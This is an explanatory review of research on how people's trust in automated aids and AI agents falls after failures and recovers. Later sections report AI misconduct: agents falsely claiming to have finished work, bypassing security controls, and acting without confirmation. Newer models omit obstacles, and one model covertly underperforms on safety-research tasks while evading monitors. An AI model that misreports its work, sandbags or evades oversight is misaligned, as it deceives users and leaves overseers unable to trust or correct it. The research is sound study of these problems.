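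Students whose alarm missed some failures responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with a perfect alarm. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds. They also did worse at tracking while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even though their alarm had never missed a failure. Across all trials, the group with false alarms was slower and less accurate at spotting failures than both the group with misses and the group with no alarm.

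Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to see the whole system as error-prone. That can't be the full explanation, because Wiczorek and colleagues found the same asymmetry after making the two errors equally visible. The students in their study saw a cue before every image and learned after every answer whether it was correct. When only 75% of the "threat" cues were right, students gave no weight to the "no threat" cues, even though 90% of those were right. Changing the accuracy of the "no threat" cues had no such effect on how students responded to "threat" cues.

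What the 70% threshold shows is still an open question. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled studies of how people respond to diagnostic aids. People were more likely to follow an alarm without checking it when more of the alarms were true, and more likely to trust silence when silence was more often right. They also cross-checked worse aids more. In Schuler's own experiments, participants who received feedback after every trial adapted separately to false alarms and misses, as Meyer's theory predicts.

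False alarms are not always worse than misses. Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots with a cockpit alert for nearby aircraft. One version made ten false alarms and ten misses in 80 events, and another made 16 false alarms and four misses. Pilots complied less with the second version, yet they detected conflicts more accurately and did better at their tracking task. Avoiding six misses evidently helped them more than six extra false alarms hurt them. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the alarm sounded on 80% of trials in which nothing was wrong.

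### Why most warnings about rare events are false

Alarms in real use usually look for something rare, and an accurate alarm for a rare event can still be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm installs software that flags duplicate invoices, and 2% of invoices are duplicates. The software flags 95% of the duplicates (its hit rate) and 5% of the others (its false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 invoices:

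| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Genuine invoices | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flags are correct, or 28%. If half of all invoices were duplicates, 95% of the same software's flags would be correct. With 2% duplicates, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 2% for half of its flags to be correct. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of the alarms from some air traffic conflict detectors may be false because real conflicts are rare. Designers also usually make alarms too sensitive because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm.

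The example also shows that a single reliability figure provides little information. The software is right about 95% of invoices, far above the 70% threshold, but software that never flagged anything would be right about 98%. A bookkeeper who sees mostly the flags will think the software is usually wrong.

Rein and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they applied their threshold to the air traffic tool. The tool passed easily if they gave it credit for staying silent about every pair of aircraft that was not in conflict, but failed if they gave no credit for silence. They concluded that a correct silence should count only if it gives the controller useful information, and that deciding this takes a controller's judgement. One of the aids in their analysis was right 95% of the time, but it caught only 40% of targets and only 40% of its alarms were true.

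### From warnings to agents that act

The 70% figure itself does not apply to agents. In a yes-or-no diagnosis where both answers are equally likely, guessing is right half the time, so an aid that is right 50% of the time contributes nothing. When Zhang and colleagues gave 36 students such an aid for sorting shapes into two categories, the students answered more slowly than without it. An agent that completes half of its hour-long assignments has done work that could not be done by guessing, so the break-even rate with checking can be far below 70%.

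A 70% threshold may be far too low for an agent whose work nobody checks. People in these experiments could usually check an alarm against its gauge in a few seconds. In the worked example, the unchecked agent needed a success rate above 90.8% to beat working by hand.

The effect of workload probably does carry over to AI agents. People often use agents so they can do something else in the meantime, which makes them like the busy drone pilots. A trial in which users give an agent their full attention will therefore tend to overstate how many of its failures they would catch in ordinary use.

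The distinction between false alarms and misses needs some adapting for AI agents. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes incorrect advice from missing advice in decision aids, but an agent can also take a wrong action. When an agent asks for approval or says it is unsure, it is in effect raising an alarm, and when it reports that a task is done, it is signalling that all is well. If it asks about every harmless step, its user may learn to approve requests without reading them. If it reports success on failed tasks, its user has reason to check everything. These are predictions by analogy, since no alarm study tested these situations.

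An agent's failure can also do more harm than an alarm's. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, uses the saying "the higher the tree, the harder it falls" for automation that helps when it is right and hurts when it fails. Someone may still be watching the gauge when an alarm fails to sound, but may know little about how an agent did a whole job. People also tend to stop watching a system that nearly always works, which makes the problem worse.

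The same base-rate arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of tasks, and an automatic checker flags its work with the same hit and false-alarm rates as the invoice software. As in the worked example, checking a task takes ten minutes, redoing it takes an hour, and an unnoticed failure wastes ten hours. Over 1,000 tasks, the user would lose about 187 hours if she checked all of them and 200 hours if she checked none. If she checked only the 68 flagged tasks, she would lose about 40 hours, even though 72% of the flags are false. If the false flags led her to ignore half of the warnings at random, the total would rise to about 120 hours.

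## Which errors cost a system its users' trust?

People can treat two equally reliable alarms differently if one raises false alarms and the other misses failures. Agents with the same success rate can also differ in which tasks they fail on. For example, one agent might process 91 of every 100 invoices correctly but fail on smudged scans and on payments that cover parts of several invoices. Another might also get 91 right and handle part-payments well, but occasionally copy 450 as 540 from a clear page. Each leaves the bookkeeper nine invoices to correct, yet she may keep using the first agent and stop using the second. The copying errors have more error salience, which is how noticeable an error is to the person who sees it and how much it seems to reveal about the agent.

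### Errors on easy tasks

In two experiments by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), people searched for targets with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid err on easy trials trusted it less, and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, than those who saw it err only on difficult ones. They also reported targets more readily and performed worse overall. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and its errors were either misses or false alarms, which had similar effects.

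These participants judged the aid as they might have judged a colleague. Suppose the bookkeeper hires a temp who she thinks is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful temp gets 1% of easy invoices and 20% of hard ones wrong, and a careless one gets 20% and 60% wrong. If she sees him fail on a hard invoice, the chance that he is careful drops from 50% to 25%. If she sees him fail on an easy one instead, it drops to about 5%, because careful temps almost never do that. After the easy failure, she should expect him to get only 42% of hard invoices right, down from 60%, even though she has not seen him try one.

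The inference is sound when skill on easy tasks and skill on hard tasks go together, as they usually do in people but may not in an AI system. Suppose the bookkeeper has either a good version of an agent, which fails on 10% of invoices, or a bad one, which fails on 40%, and each version fails as often on invoices people find easy as on those they find hard. If she starts out thinking the two versions equally likely, a single failure lowers the chance that she has the good one to 20%, whether the invoice was easy or hard.

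Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect AI to struggle with problems that humans find hard, even when it doesn't. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of a set of 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, though their expectations fell only about half as steeply as when they predicted another person's answers. They also lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one. The model is long out of date, but the experiment was about people's reasoning, which has probably changed less.

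The same habit can lead people to rely on AI too much. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. With ten problems of each kind, giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all and 10.1 if people did.

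Participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times, learning after each choice whether their pick had succeeded, and then made a final allocation. When the AI had a name and answered in a humanlike way, 55% of participants chose the best split and 34% gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% chose the best split and 15% gave the AI everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are rough, but the result suggests that a humanlike manner makes it harder to learn where a system is weak.

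Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. One group saw mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. The other group saw stranger mistakes, such as answering the same question with advice on baby food. Other parents had rated the two sets of answers as equally useless.

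Trust fell 75% further in the group that saw the strange mistakes. At the end, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use Dewey, roughly six people and fifteen, so the evidence on actual use is weak. Participants also saw only failures, though most of Dewey's answers are useful. Someone who had used it for a month would have had good answers to weigh against an occasional bad one about baby food.

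A more recent experiment found little sign that errors on easy tasks reduce use more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. They bid $0.23 on average after seeing easy errors and $0.25 after seeing hard ones, which is not a significant difference. Easy errors did lower participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than hard errors did.

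Several things could explain the discrepancy. The most complex diagrams had only seven boxes, so even the "hard" ones were not very hard. Participants saw the diagrams in rough order of difficulty, which made the pattern of failures easy to spot. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. They designed the experiment to detect a difference of about $0.05, so it could have missed a smaller one.

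The bids also varied little with the number of errors. Someone who expects the tool to succeed 90% of the time should be willing to pay up to $0.45 for a chance at $0.50, and someone who expects 50% should pay up to $0.25. Yet average bids fell only from $0.27 after one error in ten to $0.21 after five errors. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their own skill too. Even so, many of them seem to have had poor resolution, Lee and See's term for how well trust distinguishes levels of capability.

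People generalise from what they see an AI do in ways that are consistent enough to predict. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people seeing a model answer a question rightly or wrongly and judging where else it would succeed. They found that when the stakes are high, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. This is probably because people who see its good answers then trust it with questions that look similar but that it gets wrong. A better average success rate therefore doesn't guarantee better results for users.

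### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

An error is also more surprising to someone who expected none. Human factors researchers call the belief that machines perform almost flawlessly the "perfect automation schema". Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found signs of this belief in three studies with students. Participants with little experience of an automated decision aid considered it trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err.

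*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people judge machines more harshly than humans. Participants chose whether to use forecasts from a person or from a statistical algorithm. Seeing the algorithm make errors made them less willing to use it, even when they had also seen the human forecaster make larger ones. When both made the same mistake, people lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in the person.

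In the experiments reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professionals who made forecasts regularly, and this made them less accurate.

The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had watched an algorithm make errors, while Logg and colleagues mostly studied people who knew only where the advice came from. A new user of an agent is like the people in Logg's studies until the agent first visibly fails, and then like those in Dietvorst's. The bookkeeper might therefore prefer an agent to a temp at first, then prefer the temp after seeing the agent make a mistake, even though neither has become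 more or less reliable.

Later work doesn't support the idea that people generally dislike machines. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people are about equally divided when they face a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in various settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others didn't change their preference. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies by Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), found that people tend to prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans at a task and don't think the task calls for attention to them as individuals. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a human. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues point out in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that the evidence for the perfect automation schema is also mixed.

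Across three studies, Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, found that people reacted more mildly to a system's failure when the researchers described the system as "AI" rather than as "algorithmic". Their explanation is that users expect an algorithm to repeat its error because it follows fixed rules, but think of AI as something that learns.

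That reasoning is right for a rule-based program, because if it misreads a date format once, it will misread it every time until someone changes the program. The reasoning is less reliable for agents. An agent built on a language model may fail at a task once and succeed on the next attempt, so a single failure doesn't mean it will always fail. But it may not learn from the failure either, since many agents start each task with little or no memory of earlier ones. A user who forgives an agent because she expects it to learn, as a new colleague would, may see no improvement.

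### Stricter standards for machines than for people

In surveys, people often say they would accept fewer errors from a machine than from a person. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Have Lower Acceptable Error Rates than Humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) surveyed staff in a Danish radiology department after an AI tool for assessing knee arthritis had misclassified its first patient. On average, the staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from a human but 6.8% from AI. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people about traffic risk and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them.

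Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do, since participants in these studies gave up nothing by holding the machine to a higher standard. A stricter standard can also be reasonable. If every car in a fleet runs the same software, one flaw can cause the same crash in many places, while one person's bad habit affects only their own driving. But a hospital that accepts an error rate of 11.3% from its staff and only 6.8% from its AI will reject a tool with a 9% error rate, even though that is lower than the rate it accepts from its staff.

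Waymo's driverless taxis appear to meet the stricter standard. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which makes them between five and six times as safe on that measure. California nevertheless barred them from freeways on November 11, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted.

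Regulators withdrew the cars' permission in California, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Riders did not make either decision. A week later, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Many people therefore went on using the service where they could, though the number of rides doesn't show how much they trusted it.

Most people would have avoided these errors, since almost any driver knows to stop behind a line of police cars. A regulator could reasonably take them as a sign of how the cars would behave in other unusual situations, which are too rare to affect a crash rate much. An average over all driverless miles also doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways in particular. But if easy errors are as poor a guide to driving software's other behavior as they were to ChatGPT's mathematics, banning the cars because of them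 could move some trips to human drivers who crash more often.

### When an agent oversteps

The aids in these experiments could only be right or wrong, but an agent can also annoy or alarm its user by how it goes about a task. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent departed from what its user expected while carrying out a task, and left out cases where it wasn't capable enough. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

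People most often complained that an agent kept running without getting anywhere (15.4% of failures), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%) or departed from an agreed plan (11.5%). People post about what annoys or surprises them, so these shares don't measure how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 heavy users of agents. Each person read about five of the failure categories, so each category was rated by 14 to 17 people.

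| Failure | Share of failures in Reddit posts | Raters who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| States things with too much confidence | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Gives in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Responds with flattery or needless apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypasses a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

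Across all 23 categories of failure, the number of Reddit reports was unrelated to how many raters had experienced each type. Participants' memories were also a poor guide to how common a failure was. When Mittal and colleagues asked them at the start to describe a time an agent had let them down, nobody mentioned flattery, though 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said it had happened to them. Some failures evidently leave little impression and presumably do little to reduce trust.

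Participants rated bypassing a security control and exposing private information as the most serious failures, at 4.2 and 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated asking for permission too often as much less serious, at 1.9. Bypassing a security control also deterred them most clearly from delegating similar tasks again, with an average willingness of 2.1 out of 5, about 0.9 points lower than for the other categories.

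Participants expected the types of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice. Users can see when an agent flatters them, but if it gives itself access to a protected file, the only record may be in a log that nobody reads. If participants are right, the failures that would damage trust the most are the least likely to do so, because users often won't find out about them.

People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than people who could only imagine it, and were about 0.9 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues compare this to research on risk, in which people give more weight to a danger when they have read about it than when they have lived with it. Another possible explanation is that the sample consisted of heavy users, so it would have excluded anyone who had given up on agents for good after a failure. The groups also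 rated different things, since those with experience thought of their most recent incident and the others imagined one.

Different failures reduce reliance in different ways. Participants who had seen an agent overstep its authority tended to say they would restrict what it could do without asking, while those who had received a false account of its work tended to say they would check its output by hand. The most common remedy overall was changing the instructions. One participant threw away an agent's changes and redid the fix themselves, but called the failure only slightly serious and said they would probably delegate again.

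An agent can also lose trust by doing what its user asked. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can search files, run commands and send messages. After each task, they gave ratings from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
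| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, all 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest aspect, and 18 said they wanted a preview, although most considered the email itself adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret: the user regrets that the agent acted without authorization, even though the result was acceptable. But the task was to draft and send an email, and one student acknowledged having told the agent to send it but still thought it should have paused first. The students therefore expected the agent to infer that it should check with them before sending, and at least one of them noticed this expectation only afterwards.

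Pochampally and colleagues argue that trust fell because the email couldn't be unsent and reached another person, and that high stakes alone don't reduce trust. The submission task gives this some support, since choosing the wrong file could lose a student marks, yet few wanted the agent to ask first. However, the agent only identified the file and left the student to submit it. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so part of the drop in trust may be due to the email's quality. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate these explanations.

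It is reasonable for users to want to approve the email before the agent sends it, even if the agent is as likely to succeed at that as at any other task, because a check after sending comes too late, as it did with the bookkeeper's reminder. The harm an error could do is a better reason for caution than the harm it happened to do, though people often judge a decision by its outcome.

None of the students said they would refuse to use the agent, and their average agreement that they would use it in future with the right safeguards was 4.45 out of 5. Nine said they would use it only for low-risk personal tasks. The bookkeeper reacted similarly to the wrong reminder. But the students' intentions after a single 45-minute session are only a rough guide to what they would do later.

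### Failures the agent does not report

In the schedule task, 8 of the 20 students were surprised to find that OpenClaw had saved a file without telling them. The file was harmless, and one student objected only that the agent hadn't mentioned it. An omission like this matters more when the agent has failed. About 10% of the failures Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit were false accounts of what an agent had done, such as a claim to have updated a file it never touched. In one scenario they based on such posts, an agent reports success after creating an empty file and leaving three others unchanged. The user redoes the work, then rechecks every other success message from that session.

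It makes sense for users to lose more trust over a false report of success than over a wrong amount in a spreadsheet. The wrong amount casts doubt on similar amounts, but the false report casts doubt on every report the agent has made. After an agent wrongly tells a bookkeeper "all reminders sent," the bookkeeper can no longer rely on that message to decide what to check.

In the worked example, an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, and its user spends an average of 21 minutes per task if she checks everything. If the agent reported every failure, she could skip the checks and redo only the failed tasks, which would reduce the average to 11 minutes. If it reported only half its failures and she didn't check the rest of its work, the average would rise to 38 minutes. The agent would have to report more than about 83% of its failures before she should accept its other work unchecked, assuming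 it never reports a failure when it has succeeded.

Users may trust an agent more if it reports fewer of its failures. Suppose two agents each fail on one task in ten. The first always reports its failures, while the second never does, and its user notices only a third of them. The first will seem to succeed 90% of the time and the second almost 97%. Until its user discovers the hidden failures, the second agent will probably earn more trust, although its user is worse off.

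Newer models don't necessarily report their failures better. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI (2026) found that these two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Users might therefore have more reason than before to check whether a task is really finished, although extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

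Underperformance can be even harder to spot when the agent hands over some work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16% in matched tasks framed as research on making models more capable. The model did not disclose the difference, and OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed it. Someone who saw only the safety work could easily have thought 10% was the best the model could do.

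## How far does trust fall after a failure, and how does it recover?

When users discover a failure, their trust tends to drop at once and return slowly. Lee and Moray (1992) tracked this in an early experiment where participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, controlling two pumps and a heater by hand or leaving any of them on automatic. Participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), trust rose mildly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault. Each good trial added so little trust that it would take many to make up for one fault.

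### What a single failure costs

Lee and Moray's participants met only two faults, but many agents fail far more often. Yang and colleagues tested aids that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then saw 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen before. For each pair, participants picked the picture they thought they had seen, received the aid's recommendation, picked again and learned whether their final answer was correct. After each pair, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

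| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

It took roughly two to four right recommendations to regain the trust lost after one wrong one. The amount trust changed after each recommendation did not depend significantly on how reliable the aid was. Trust still ended lower with less reliable aids because they failed more often. After the last trial, it averaged 57 with the 70% reliable aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid.

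The outcome also mattered. When participants had the right answer and the aid contradicted them, they lost 5.0 points of trust if they switched to its answer and 3.7 if they kept their own. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result, because the aid was equally wrong in both cases. But participants chose whether to switch, so how sure they felt may also have differed between the two cases. If the effect is real, a bookkeeper who catches a wrong reminder before it goes out will lose less trust in her agent than one who hears about it from the customer.

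Participants gave the aid more credit for a right answer when their own first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2 points). They also seemed to penalise it more for a wrong answer when their own had been right, but that difference could be due to chance. People who use an agent to avoid doing a task never produce a first answer, so they may not notice when the agent gets something right that they would have got wrong.

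### A model of falling and recovering trust

These adjustments have to shrink as experience accumulates. If each success kept adding 1.2 points and each failure kept taking away 3.7, trust in a 90% reliable aid would rise by 284 points over 400 trials, on a scale that stops at 100.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a model with this property. A person keeps two running counts, a for successes and b for failures, and her trust is

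a/(a + b).

The counts start at values that reflect her expectations. Each success then adds a weight s to a, and each failure adds a weight f to b. (Formally, a and b are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion, and trust is its mean.)

Suppose the agent's success rate is p. After n tasks it has succeeded on about pn of them and failed on about (1 − p)n, so trust is about

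(a₀ + pns)/(a₀ + b₀ + pns + (1 − p)nf),

where a₀ and b₀ are the starting counts. As n grows, the starting counts become negligible and n cancels out, which leaves

ps/(ps + (1 − p)f).

If successes and failures have equal weight, trust settles at the success rate. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, trust in a 90% reliable system settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. The system would have to succeed about 96.4% of the time for trust to settle at 0.9.

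| Success rate | Long-run trust, equal weights | Long-run trust, failures count triple | Trust after 40 trials in Yang and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The observed figures fall between the two predictions. They would fit each failure counting 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success if trust had settled by the fortieth trial, but it may not have. A trust rating below the success rate doesn't prove that people trust the system too little, because a rating of 0.75 is not the same as expecting success 75% of the time.

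The model also gives a recovery time. A failure adds f to b, and trust returns to its old level only when a has grown in the same proportion. If trust was t before the failure, that takes

(t/(1 − t)) × (f/s)

successes. With failures counting triple, someone whose trust was 0.8 needs 12 successes to get back there, and someone whose trust was 0.95 needs 57. For a bookkeeper who gives her agent one job per working day, that is a little over two weeks in the first case and more than 11 weeks in the second. An agent that fails one time in ten will usually fail again before either has fully recovered. Her trust therefore drifts down until recovery takes only nine successes, which happens at 0.75.

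A failure lowers trust most when it comes early. Suppose a user starts with a success count of 4 and a failure count of 1, which gives a trust of 0.8, and that each success adds 1 to its count and each failure adds 3. If the agent fails on its first task, her trust falls to 0.5. If it fails after ten successes, her trust falls from 0.93 to 0.78, and after 100 successes it falls only from 0.99 to 0.96. But in this model, two users who have seen the same numbers of successes and failures end up with the same trust, whatever the order.

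The model also shows that people can react more strongly to failure than to success without overreacting. If someone gives both outcomes equal weight and her trust is 0.75, a failure will still move her trust three times as far as a success would, because she was expecting a success. The roughly threefold difference that Yang and colleagues measured is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own. Guo and Yang's evidence is better because they estimated the weights directly, and they found that failures counted for more than successes for most participants.

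The data for testing the Beta model came from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while the drones' software, which was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, looked for threats. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model learned from a new participant's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, and its predictions were off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and Moray's older model, adapted to use the same data, was off by about 0.10. The Beta model can therefore follow a person's trust when it regularly receives new ratings, which is easier than forecasting trust from a record of the agent's work alone.

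### Where people depart from the model

Some people hardly respond to evidence. Four of the 39 participants, whom Guo and Yang call disbelievers, reported almost no trust in the drones throughout. Others, whom they call oscillators, gave ratings that swung up and down in a way the model didn't capture. The model also gives every failure the same weight, although outcomes affected trust in the picture experiment and errors on easy tasks can reduce trust more than errors on hard ones.

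A longer experiment partly supports the model. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Two groups of 22 students each received 20 correct diagnoses over two hours and then a wrong one. One group had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start.

That early failure sharply reduced trust, and the drop was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The model predicts this because a failure stays in its count permanently. It also predicts that a second failure will reduce trust less than the first, as it did.

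The students who saw no early failure fit less well. Their trust rose at first, but the wrong diagnosis at the end took it slightly below where it had started, despite the 20 correct ones in between. If their starting trust was equivalent to 0.8, that failure must have counted more than five times as much as a success. This is probably because people give extra weight to what has just happened. These students rated their trust right after the failure, and the experiment ended there, so we don't know how much of the drop would have lasted.

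In another experiment, trust barely responded to reliability. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether 300 images were mostly orange or mostly blue, with advice from an automated assistant. The assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points for half of the workers and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Everyone learned the correct answer after each image.

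Trust was higher throughout in the group that started with a perfect assistant, and it didn't change significantly in either group as reliability shifted by 50 points. The model predicts that the two groups would finish with the same trust, because by the end the assistant had been right on about 225 images for everyone. Online workers who rate their trust 30 times in a tedious task may stop thinking about the question, which would flatten their ratings. But the gap between the groups suggests that first impressions can last longer than the model predicts.

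Guo and Yang acknowledge that their trust model assumes constant reliability, which is a poor assumption for agents whose developers keep replacing the underlying model. Suppose a user with the same starting counts and weights as before has seen an agent succeed on 70 of 100 tasks, which puts her trust at 0.45. The developer then releases a version that succeeds 95% of the time. After 20 more tasks with one failure, her trust has risen only to 0.50, while a newcomer who has seen only those 20 tasks is at 0.85. The experienced user would do better to discount her old counts after an upgrade, but she can do that only if she knows the agent has changed.

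The model also assumes that people learn of each outcome immediately. If 30 of an agent's tasks seem to have succeeded, the same user's trust reaches 0.97, and one new failure would lower it to 0.89. If she instead discovers that five of the 30 had actually failed, she has to recount them as failures, and her trust falls to 0.64. Discovering hidden errors can therefore quickly undo trust that took weeks to build.

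### Failures by language models

People who use a language model's work don't seem to change their minds about it drastically. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 US adults used a simulated AI assistant for three kinds of task. The researchers scripted its answers to be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants did ten of each, in random order. Each time, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

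Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. The researchers calculated this benchmark from what participants had said beforehand they would believe after one more right or wrong answer. People reacted less to actual successes and failures than their own predictions implied. This may be related to the gap that Mittal and colleagues found between imagined and experienced failures.

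Slow updating is consistent with the evidence that failures count for more than successes, because a person can underreact to both and still react more strongly to failures. Biswas and colleagues also asked for an estimate of accuracy, which may be steadier than a rating of trust.

Participants carried their impressions from one task to the next. Someone who finished one task with an estimate 30 points higher than another participant's started the next task about nine points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake because they think a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, since better systems tend to be better at many things, and people who don't know how an assistant works can reasonably treat its skill at grammar as some evidence of its skill at travel planning. But this carryover means that people may trust an agent less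 with their calendar after it fails with their invoices, even if it has never made a calendar mistake.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements from ChatGPT and similar systems. Of those who used such systems, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% significantly.

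These figures don't measure the effect of a single failure. Only 68% of users were sure they had ever seen a false statement of this kind, so some whose trust was unchanged may have had no reason to change it. Others lost trust during the survey, after reading its example. One wrote that every answer they had ever received now made them feel insecure. The survey responses also date from December 2024 and January 2025, when the models were much weaker.

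About one in nine participants described adjusting their trust to what was at stake. One reported trusting the information completely when an error would be harmless, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. Lee and See call this specificity. A single trust rating for the whole system would not have shown this difference.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

After a mistake, an agent can try to restore trust with a message about it as well as with a better result. Researchers call this trust repair and have studied it mostly with robots. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) distinguishes apologies, which express regret; explanations, which give the reason for a failure; promises, which state an intention to do better; and denials, which reject responsibility and often shift the blame.

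On average, robots' attempts to repair trust help very little. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert pooled 22 robot studies with 3,763 participants to compare repair attempts with no attempt. They found a small but statistically significant effect, with apologies and explanations working best (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

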